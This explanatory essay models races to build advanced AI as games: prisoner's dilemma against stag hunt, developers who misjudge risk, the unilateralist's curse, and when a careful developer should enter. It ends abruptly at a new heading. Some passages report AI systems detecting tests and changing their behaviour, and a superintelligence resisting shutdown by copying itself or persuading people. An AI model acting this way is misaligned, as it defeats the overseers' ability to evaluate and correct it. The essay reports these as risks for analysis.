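# Arms races in advanced AI when one developer misjudges the stakes

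## The race to build advanced AI as a game

Two companies can each build an AI system that could bring its owner an enormous prize, or cause a catastrophe for everyone if humans lose control of it. Both judge the danger too high, and each is content to hold back as long as the other does. Then one company wrongly comes to believe that building is safe, and the other has to reconsider whether to hold back.

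Commentators usually call this situation an AI race, in which two or more developers (companies or states) push towards advanced AI, at least partly because each expects the others to. "Advanced AI" here covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks, and superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. The familiar argument for racing is that someone else will build advanced AI anyway, and that it would be worse if they did. In July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, Axios described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The term has an exact meaning, and whether it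 fits matters because restraint collapses in a prisoner's dilemma even when both developers would like it to last, whereas in a closely related game, the stag hunt, it can survive without enforcement.

### Moves, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game has players, moves and payoffs. Here the players are two developers, A and B, and each can either build (continue towards advanced AI) or hold (refrain). Payoffs are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. When an outcome is uncertain, its payoff is an average over what might happen, weighted by probability.

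A player's best response is the move that gives it the best outcome, given what the other player does. A move that is best whatever the other player does is a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves from which no player gains by changing its own move alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by switching shops alone. The theory identifies stable outcomes but does not predict which one the players will reach, and a stable outcome can be bad for everybody.

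*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong by a philosophy instructor, illustrates an ordinary arms race with a simple numerical example. Building nuclear weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, but a country that alone has them can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder therefore ends with 1 and its rival with −2. If both build, neither can take anything and each ends with −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better to build whatever the other does, yet both would be better off at 0 if neither built.

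### The threshold between two games

Advanced AI differs from the bomb in this story because it may also harm the side that builds it. The post models this with four quantities and assumes that only the AI finished first matters. Let *p* be the chance that this AI causes a catastrophe, *W* the payoff from winning safely, *L* the payoff when the rival wins safely, and *d* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, which both sides suffer equally.

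If neither developer builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pd*, because it wins the prize *W* if all goes well and loses *d* if it does not. Its rival can expect (1 − *p*)*L* − *pd*. If both build, each finishes first half the time and can expect (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 − *pd*.

Let *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *d* = 9, so the winner gains what the loser loses, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Suppose first that *p* is 5%. Each cell below lists A's payoff first, then B's.

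| *p* = 5% | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| **A builds** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

A does better by building whether B holds (0.50 rather than 0) or builds (−0.45 rather than −1.40). Building is the dominant strategy for both, but they end up worse off than if both had held. *Axios*'s label is therefore correct at this level of risk, but the game changes if *p* rises to 30%.

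| *p* = 30% | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −3.4, −2.0 |
| **A builds** | −2.0, −3.4 | −2.7, −2.7 |

A still prefers to build if B builds, because −2.7 is better than −3.4. But if B holds, A would now lose 2.0 by building, so it prefers to hold. Neither move is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both hold and one where both build. Both developers prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

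The point at which one game turns into the other follows from a single comparison. Against a rival that holds, holding yields 0 and building yields (1 − *p*)*W* − *pd*. The two are equal when

*p\** = *W* / (*W* + *d*),

which with these numbers is 1/10. Below 10% the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. The other comparison never changes sign: against a rival that builds, joining in improves a developer's payoff by (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2, which is positive as long as winning beats losing and catastrophe is not certain.

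*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this formula against a claim Hunter Ash made on social media in 2026, that mutual restraint could work only for someone who put the probability of doom well above 50%. Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas making a superintelligence and "firing" it are one act, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. The point about retaliation seems right, but the 50% figure does not follow from it. The threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%.

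The argument therefore depends on the ratio of *d* to *W*, about which people can reasonably disagree. A reader of the post objected that the prize might be as large as the loss or larger, for instance to someone who expects AI to defeat ageing and who would otherwise die of it. The ratio also depends on whose payoffs are counted. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks of their work, pointed out in Time in 2023 that a researcher or investor seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, while most other people have little reason to. A developer with such a large private *W* will face a prisoner's dilemma at levels of risk where the public would see a stag hunt.

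### Why restraint depends on belief

*Axios* explained its label by saying that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Both points are true in both tables, and a developer's worst outcome at both 5% and 30% is to hold while its rival builds. But a prisoner's dilemma also requires that a developer would build even if it were sure the others would hold, and the danger of stopping alone is not evidence for that.

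What an agreement must do depends on which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other side can exploit a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the promise once it trusts the other to keep it too, so the agreement needs to provide that assurance. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), rank the stag hunt as the easier problem because whatever would solve the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt.

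At *p* = 30%, a developer that holds does 0.7 worse than if it had built (−3.4 against −2.7) when its rival builds, and 2.0 better when its rival holds. Holding is therefore the better bet if the developer thinks the probability that its rival will hold is above 0.7/2.7, or about 26%. The required probability rises as *p* nears the threshold, reaching about 81% at *p* = 12%. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to build or hold will hold only if it puts *p* above roughly 18%. Between 10% and 18%, therefore, the two developers are in a stag hunt but may still race.

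In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the general argument to the United States and China, calling the stag hunt a "trust dilemma". Besides loss of control, they count two other dangers of a race. A rival might go to war to stop a project that threatened to leave it defenceless, and whoever controlled a superintelligence could overturn the political order at home. The larger these dangers are, the wider the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one, and the less certain each side needs to be that the other will cooperate. They therefore conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". The arithmetic above supports this conclusion if *p* is high enough.

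The threshold *p\** does not depend on *L*, so fear of a rival's victory can never by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, as the LessWrong post rightly notes. But *L* does affect how much trust is needed. If a safe win by the rival is worth −5 instead of −1, the required probability at *p* = 30% rises from 26% to 51%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also answers, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because of the incentive to break out and the fear that others would do so. Above the threshold, developers that trust each other no longer have that incentive, but without such trust, the fear that a rival will break out can still be enough to make a developer do the same. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its system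 but builds it anyway, because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one and considers that just as ruinous.

Racing is an equilibrium of both games, so seeing developers race does not show which game they are in. Grace made a related point in April 2026 in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, where rival cities try to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. A neighbouring city's efforts are no evidence about what is inside the horse. She worries that people who mistake racing for an incentive to race will give up on coordination because they assume nobody else could be persuaded to stop.

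In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) uses a story to explain how sensible players might arrive at the worse equilibrium. Two tenants who like candles share a duplex whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. If they did, one lit candle will burn down the whole house, and neither tenant would take that chance if living alone. But if one tenant lights candles anyway, the other adds no danger by doing the same and might as well enjoy them. Conitzer finds this equilibrium crazy. He suggests that the tenants drifted into it because they had always lit tiny, harmless candles, and still expected each other to light candles when the shops had only very large ones left.

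### What the simple game leaves out

The flammable house and the LessWrong game both rest on the assumption that two builders are no more dangerous than one. Conitzer tests this assumption in a game where building earns the builder 1 and does expected damage *r* to each player. If one project is as dangerous as two, the game is a stag hunt at *r* = 3/2, where anyone who builds gets −1/2 and a player who holds off while the other builds gets −3/2. If the damage from two projects adds up, holding off is dominant at the same *r*, because even a developer whose rival is building gets −2 by building and −3/2 by holding off. At *r* = 3/4, the additive version is a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone builder gains 1/4 and two builders lose 1/2 each. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions.

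The results in the 30% table also depend heavily on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe. If the loser's AI had its own independent 30% chance of causing it, the joint risk from two projects would be 51%, and the payoff when both build would fall from −2.7 to about −4.6. That is well below −3.4, the payoff from holding while the rival builds, so a rival's decision to build would no longer be a reason to follow. The LessWrong author concedes in the comments that holding can become the only equilibrium at high *p* if a loser's AI is dangerous too.

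The game also treats holding as complete abstention, and some of the disagreement over labels comes from models that do not. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assumes that exactly one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The countries choose only between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The result is still similar, in that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed that advantage.

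In a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning safely later, and that a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, their formulas give a stag hunt when a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that range the only stable outcome is a race, and above it each state pauses whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

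Real developers also move more than once. Repetition usually helps cooperation because a player can punish a breach in the next round, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield say that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason. But there may be no next round if the first developer to finish gains a decisive lead or loses control of what it has built.

The most important simplification for the two companies at the start is that both players know *p* and it is the same for both. Nobody has measured this number, so developers have to guess. Grace, in Time, describes a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons that a sprint might drown them all but "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". Suppose that B puts the risk at 30% and A mistakenly puts it at 5%. A uses the 5% table, where building is best whatever B does. B uses the 30%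 table, where it would hold if A did, but because A will build, B has to choose between −3.4 and −2.7.

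## How a developer can misjudge the stakes, and why one of many probably will

A developer can mistakenly decide to build because it underestimates the risk, as A does. It can also overestimate the prize, underestimate the loss, or think AI is too ordinary a technology for either the prize or the loss to matter much. From here on, a *mistaken developer* is one that builds because its estimate is wrong and would hold if its estimate were correct. A *careful developer* judges the risk too high, so it would hold if all the others did.

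### Errors about the risk, the prize and the loss

Nobody knows the true values of *p*, *W* and *d*, so the calculations below are illustrations. Suppose that B's table is correct, as in the first row. Each later row changes what a developer believes, but not the facts.

| The developer believes that | *p* | *W* | *d* | Building alone seems to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true values hold | 30% | 1 | 9 | −2.00 |
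| the risk is small | 5% | 1 | 9 | 0.50 |
| the prize is four times larger | 30% | 4 | 9 | 0.10 |
| the loss is only twice the prize | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| the risk is lower and the prize is double | 17% | 2 | 9 | 0.13 |

The last row matters because errors multiply. Building alone looks worthwhile when the odds of catastrophe, *p*/(1 − *p*), are below *W*/*d*. The true odds are 0.43 and the true ratio is 0.11, so a developer builds only if its errors combine to a factor of more than about 3.9. Two fairly modest mistakes, halving the odds and doubling the prize, are enough. A developer whose only error is to put *p* at 15% still expects −0.5 from building, so it holds.

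Experts can be wrong by factors like these about their own work. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). Developers of advanced AI may have even less to go on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Well-informed people could put the risk on either side of a 10% threshold.

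The usual reason for a very large *W* is the belief that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues report two reasons to doubt this. Spies might steal the advantage before it became lasting, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same three authors, also says that racers may overestimate the upside.

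A developer might set *d* too low because it expects to switch off any system that misbehaves, which would make a loss of control harmful but recoverable. Rendall and colleagues call this a fallacy, arguing that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have reason to prevent its own shutdown and could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. The mistake is easy to make because an off switch may work on every system weaker than the one the developer is trying to build.

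### AI as an ordinary technology

Some sceptics don't particularly dispute the ratio of loss to prize, but think both are small because AI will neither let anyone control the world nor destroy it. They point out that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction.

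Suppose a developer judges all the stakes to be 4% of their true size, so that *W* is 0.04 and *d* is 0.36. The threshold *p\** is still 10%, and at *p* = 30% the developer still expects a loss from building alone, but only of 0.08. If nothing else were at stake, it would hold. But the developer also sells the AI it builds, and an ordinary commercial profit of 0.1 turns the expected loss into an expected gain of 0.02.

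The same profit barely matters at the true stakes, where it raises −2 to −1.9 and moves the threshold from 10% to 11%. At the shrunken stakes, it moves the threshold to 35%. This developer could therefore accept B's figure of 30% and keep building, because it takes "catastrophe" to mean a much milder accident.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches a similar result with an index of how severe a coordination failure is. When developers discount existential risk, the index falls from about 3,981 to about 1,000, close to its values for climate change and bank runs, but they still race. The scale is the paper's own, so only the direction of the change is very informative. Disbelief may also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues note that a state that does not take superintelligence seriously has less reason to start a preventive war over a rival's project.

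### Mistaken, irrational or differently motivated

A mistaken developer reasons correctly from a wrong estimate of *p*. An irrational developer fails to choose the best move even by its own estimates. For example, it puts *p* at 30%, expects its rival to hold, and builds anyway. Outsiders who see only that a developer is building may find it hard to tell whether it is mistaken or irrational, but better evidence about *p* should stop a mistaken developer and might have no effect on an irrational one.

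An experiment suggests that people may respond less to risk than the payoff tables assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. The data did not support the preregistered comparison between risk levels, and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. Drawing also on a model, they point to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The risk in the game was private, whereas a catastrophe would hit everyone, and failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. But if real developers are as insensitive to *p*, correcting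 their estimates will achieve less than the tables suggest.

A developer may also have its facts right but want something different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out one such case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. In the terms used here, *W* is the 1,360 years gained, *d* is the 40 years lost, and *W*/(*W* + *d*) gives the same 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, and a leader who thought this way would still build at *p* = 30% without misjudging the danger.

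Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The comparison leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct and have no say in the decision. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this stance was correct. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström classes the paper as accelerationist and calls that position abhorrent.

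These values do not always favour haste. When Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time, some developers with a high starting risk do best to wait, typically for less than ten years. For many parameter settings, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Even when higher income is the only benefit considered, the acceptable risk from AI depends on how much people value extra consumption. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) estimates the one-time chance of extinction worth accepting for economic growth of 10% a year. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, that chance is 33%. If each doubling is worth less than the one before, it drops to 2% or less, because people value a longer life at today's standard of living more than extra consumption. With those same preferences, it rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates.

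*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from such cases that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity. For example, a leader with a threshold of 33% would not build at *p* = 40%. If better techniques brought *p* down to 30%, that leader would build, exposing everyone to a 30% risk instead of none.

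### Games in which the players see different payoffs

In 1977 Bennett proposed the hypergame, a model in which each player has its own version of the game. *Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines it as a set of players and a perceived game for each one. A perceived game lists who the player thinks is taking part, what moves each participant has and how each ranks the outcomes. The player can be wrong about any of these. A well-known early application analysed the fall of France, where the misperception was about which moves were available.

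A and B from the previous section are in a hypergame, because A believes the 5% table and B believes the 30% table. If neither knows this, A expects B to build, since building is the dominant strategy for both players in A's table. B sees a stag hunt and may well hold, trusting A to do the same. If B does hold, A builds alone, and if B's table is correct, the expected payoffs are −2.0 for A and −3.4 for B. Hypergame theorists call this kind of unexpected outcome a strategic surprise. Each player may also think the other irrational, although both chose sensibly by their own tables.

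An equilibrium of this hypergame has to be an equilibrium in both tables. Both developers holding is stable in B's table but not in A's, so the only equilibrium is for both to build. B loses its good equilibrium even though its own beliefs about the risk haven't changed.

Trencsenyi and colleagues call a game a second-level hypergame when at least one player knows that the others may see it differently. The game becomes one if B discovers A's estimate, and B then knows that A will build. A's discovery of B's 30% estimate helps only if A treats it as evidence that its own estimate of 5% is too low.

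### The most optimistic estimate decides

When several developers can build advanced AI, the risk depends on the chance that at least one of them misjudges the stakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this chance can be high even if each developer is fairly reliable. In one of their examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases them, so the temperature falls for everybody. All twenty may have had the common good in mind, and the average of their estimates may even have been accurate, but the highest estimate determined the outcome, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the goods.

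In the mathematical version, *N* agents each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If *q* is the chance that one agent wrongly arrives at a positive number, the chance that at least one of *N* independent agents does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Let the true value be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent mistakes the value for positive when its error exceeds 1, so *q* is about 16%. With five agents, the chance that at least one builds is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

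The same figures can describe the AI game. When *W* is 1 and *d* is 9, a lone builder's payoff is 1 − 10*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 10%. Suppose that the true *p* is 30% and developers' estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About 16% of developers will put *p* below 10%, and the chance that at least one of ten makes this mistake is again 82%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that chance falls to 21%. The curse therefore depends on how widely developers disagree as well as on how many there are. The calculation doesn't assume that developers are selfish, but a smaller error is enough to make a developer build if it also counts a private prize.

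The weakest assumption here is that developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same papers, hire from one another and may trust the same flawed safety tests. If half the variance of their errors comes from a common source, the chance that at least one of ten is mistaken drops from 82% to about 54%. If they all make exactly the same error, it drops to 16%, the same as for a single developer. But when the shared error is optimistic, few or no careful developers remain.

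Self-selection, by contrast, raises the chance of a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues observe that agents who judge an initiative harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so those who have the means are not a fair sample of opinion. Founders of AI companies are a likely example. If only people with above-average estimates start companies in the model, the chance that any one founder is mistaken doubles to 32%, and the chance that at least one of five is mistaken rises from 58% to 85%. The true figure could be lower if some founders entered the field because they feared AI, though they too may overrate the safety of their own project.

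Ordinary institutions often limit the unilateralist's curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) finds it hard to imagine a single city starting a global geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world. A drug researcher can safely send a doubtful molecule on to further testing, because the later stages are meant to find side effects, and a market economy benefits from entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. He thinks the curse is a problem where such safeguards are missing, which happens with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He regards future AI as a case of all three.

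### Deferring to the group

Anyone who knows about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents start by sharing their data and reasoning, although this may be slow, may spread dangerous information and may not bring them to agree. An agent can also discount its own optimism without talking to the others, by asking what the initiative would be worth if they had all considered it and declined. That is the only case in which its own decision makes a difference. In one example with four agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. If the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 9% under this rule, compared with about 50% if each acts on any estimate above 0.

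Few people can do such calculations reliably, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose leaving the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. Agents may keep their own opinions but should not act on them alone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year. In the model, a majority of five independent agents would approve an initiative worth −1 only about 3% of the time. National laws are a weaker remedy for a global danger, because the country with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to permit it.

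Deference can also block good actions. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, lists people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that people already conform too readily and that a general rule of deferring to others would slow progress everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same security clearance. But they suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and they suggest that the vote might include the people affected by the decision. Including them would also reduce the bias from self-selection, since a vote among only AI founders would leave out everyone who had thought the project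 too dangerous to start.

The objection is strongest where the group shares a prejudice or where a mistake can be undone. A loss of control over advanced AI might be permanent, so wrongly deciding to build it is much worse than wrongly deciding to wait, at least for anyone who does not accept Bostrom's more recent calculation about lifespans. But the same logic can also work against a pause. If an agreement needs every developer's signature, the developer with the lowest opinion of it can block it, just as any permanent member can veto a UN Security Council resolution.

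All these remedies require the most optimistic agent to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation from the vote, but that would not stop it from carrying out the project.

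## Whether a careful developer should race a reckless one

A careful developer would prefer that both developers hold, but that outcome is no longer possible once its rival is building. In the simple game, it should then build too, because building raises its payoff by (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2, which is positive whenever the probability of disaster, *p*, is below 1. For example, with *W* = 1, *L* = −1, *d* = 9 and *p* = 99%, building yields −8.91 and holding yields −8.92.

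The strange advice to join the race depends on the assumption that racing adds no danger. It also depends on how much worse a rival's safe win (*L*) is for the developer than its own (*W*). The gain from joining shrinks as *L* approaches *W* and disappears when they are equal.

### The entry condition

Suppose that the rival will certainly build, and the careful developer has to decide whether to enter the race. Let *q* be its chance of finishing first if it enters, and *a* the risk of catastrophe from its own AI. The rival's AI carries a risk of *b* if the rival has no competition and *b′* if it has to race. As before, only the AI finished first matters. Entry pays only if

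*q*[(1 − *a*)*W* − *ad*] + (1 − *q*)[(1 − *b′*)*L* − *b′d*] > (1 − *b*)*L* − *bd*.

The left side is the developer's expected payoff if it enters the race, averaged over who finishes first, and the right side is its expected payoff if it stays out.

With the earlier payoffs, and with *q* at 50%, *b* at 30% and *b′* at 40%, a developer that stays out has an expected payoff of −3.4. If it enters and loses, it can expect −4.2, which is worse because the race has made the rival hurry. If it enters and wins, it can expect 1 − 10*a*. The two outcomes are equally likely, so entering is better than staying out only if *a* is below 36%. The table shows how this break-even risk changes with the assumptions.

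| *L* | *b′* | *q* | Entry pays only if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| −1 | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| −1 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| −1 | 40% | 15% | no value |

If racing has no effect on the rival, the developer should enter as long as its own AI's risk is below 44%. This limit is considerably higher than the rival's risk because the developer gains so much by winning. The limit falls to 36% if entry makes the rival more dangerous. It falls to 28% if a safe win by the rival would leave the developer no worse off than if nobody had built, since the developer then has less reason to prevent that win. If the developer doesn't care who wins, only safety matters, and its own risk must be below 20%.

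A developer that is unlikely to win has less reason to enter, because its main effect would be to hurry the likely winner. Even a developer with a perfectly safe AI would do better to stay out if *q* is below about 15%.

Entering the race can also benefit the developer while making a catastrophe more likely. In the second row, an entrant whose own risk is 35% raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 30% to 37.5% but still gains slightly. People who don't care which developer wins would want it to stay out unless its risk was below 20%.

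Racing may make the entrant's own AI more dangerous too. Suppose that either AI would carry a 30% risk without competition, and that racing raises both risks equally. Entering the race is no longer worthwhile once each risk exceeds about 38%, so an increase of about eight percentage points reverses the simple game's result that the developer should enter.

At the other extreme, a developer might regard a rival's victory as no better than extinction. With *L* = −9, entering is the better choice at any *a* below 100%. Katzke and Futerman make this assumption in their example of the United States and China. They contrast it with the view of Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. When scientists discussed whether the first test might destroy the atmosphere, he thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agrees with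 Compton puts *L* well above −*d*, so the decision depends heavily on *a*, *b* and *b′*.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe does not affect a race already under way. In Tan's model, two players watch the value of AGI rise, and either can deploy it at any time. The first to deploy pays a cost and wins the prize if the AI is safe, while the other gets little or nothing. If the AI is not safe, both suffer the same loss.

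Suppose the prize is 1, the loss is 9, the risk is 30%, the deployment cost is 0.1, and the second player gets none of the prize. Going first yields −2.1 and going second yields −2.7. Both figures include an expected loss of 2.7, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. If the loss doubles to 18, the figures become −4.8 and −5.4, and going first is still better by 0.6.

Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of prizes for which a player expects to lose by deploying but would still rather deploy than let its rival do so. In this example, the region runs from 0.14, above which going first is better than going second, to 4, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. Doubling the loss raises the upper limit to 7.9 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region.

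This follows from the assumption that if a player waits, its rival will deploy immediately, with the same risk. In the nuclear standoff that Tan uses as a comparison, a side that waits can keep the peace, so its payoff from waiting is about 0, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan argues that AGI is different because the race has already begun and the opponent will accelerate by default. That may fairly describe a mistaken developer, which builds regardless of what others do. But if the rival would hold as long as others did, the assumption leaves out the good equilibrium of the stag hunt, in which everyone holds.

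Even against a rival that is sure to deploy, the cancellation fails if the rival spends somewhat longer on safety research. Tan's formula assumes that the risk falls as developers spend more time on this research. If the rival took a quarter longer, the risk would fall from 30% to about 22%. Going second would then be worth −2.0, slightly better than −2.1 for going first.

The entry condition generalizes this result. It multiplies the loss *d* by *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b′* − *b*, the change in the overall chance of catastrophe when the developer enters. If all three risks are equal, as in Tan's basic model, this change is zero and *d* drops out. Otherwise, a larger *d* is a reason to stay out if entry makes catastrophe more likely and a reason to enter if it makes catastrophe less likely.

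Tan calls this last incentive the "saviour premium". Suppose a player puts its own risk of causing a catastrophe at 20% and its rival's at 30%. Preventing the rival's deployment is then worth 0.9 to the player, nearly as much as the prize, so it would deploy first even if the technology were worthless. The people who worry most about catastrophe therefore have the strongest incentive to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Two rivals can easily each believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

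Tan proposes making the winner share the prize. If the second player received a large enough share, it would have little reason to go first. In the example above, a prize of 1 justifies deployment until the share reaches about 43%, because a developer loses so little by deploying. Tan also suggests requiring a developer to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. To match the full social cost, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from global ruin. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage deployment.

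Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, since it would only raise estimates of a loss that cancels out. This conclusion depends on the same assumption about waiting, because a disaster that convinced the rival to stop would change what a player could expect from waiting.

### Beliefs about costs and timelines

Abraham and colleagues also treat catastrophe as a shared cost that a slower country cannot escape. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. Let *x* be a country's chance of coming first if it keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates, and let *G* be the difference in value between coming first and second. Accelerating against a slow rival pays only if

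(½ − *x*)*G* > *c*.

If *x* = 30% and *G* = 8, the left side is 1.6. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe that *c* is 1, and in a stag hunt if both believe it is 3. But once its rival has accelerated, a country bears *c* whatever it does, so it gains 1.6 by accelerating too, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. The second country would do better to keep to the baseline pace if its acceleration added more than 1.6 to the shared cost.

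They also examine how the expected arrival of AGI affects restraint. In this version, countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, they earn interim returns, such as profits from weaker AI. Let *g* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Mutual restraint is stable if

*g*/(1 − *g*) × [(½ − *x*)*G* − *c*]

is smaller than the interim return a country would give up by accelerating alone.

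With *c* = 1, the bracket is 0.6. The interim advantage of restraint must then exceed 0.07 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, 0.6 if the chance is 50%, and 5.4 if it is 90%. Short timelines therefore make restraint harder when countries care more about coming first than about the danger.

The opposite can happen when the danger seems larger. With *c* = 3, the bracket is −1.4. If accelerating alone brings an extra 0.5 in interim returns, restraint is stable only when the chance of AGI in each round is above about 26%. When AGI seems more distant than that, the immediate profit outweighs the risk of catastrophe. The commercial developer in the previous section, which thinks AI is an ordinary technology, behaves similarly.

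Both countries in this model have the same beliefs. Abraham and colleagues leave differences in perception for later work, so their results do not directly cover a careful country facing a mistaken one. They do find that a country wants to accelerate whenever it believes its rival will, so a false belief that the rival will accelerate could have the same effect.

### A leader that pauses while its rival races

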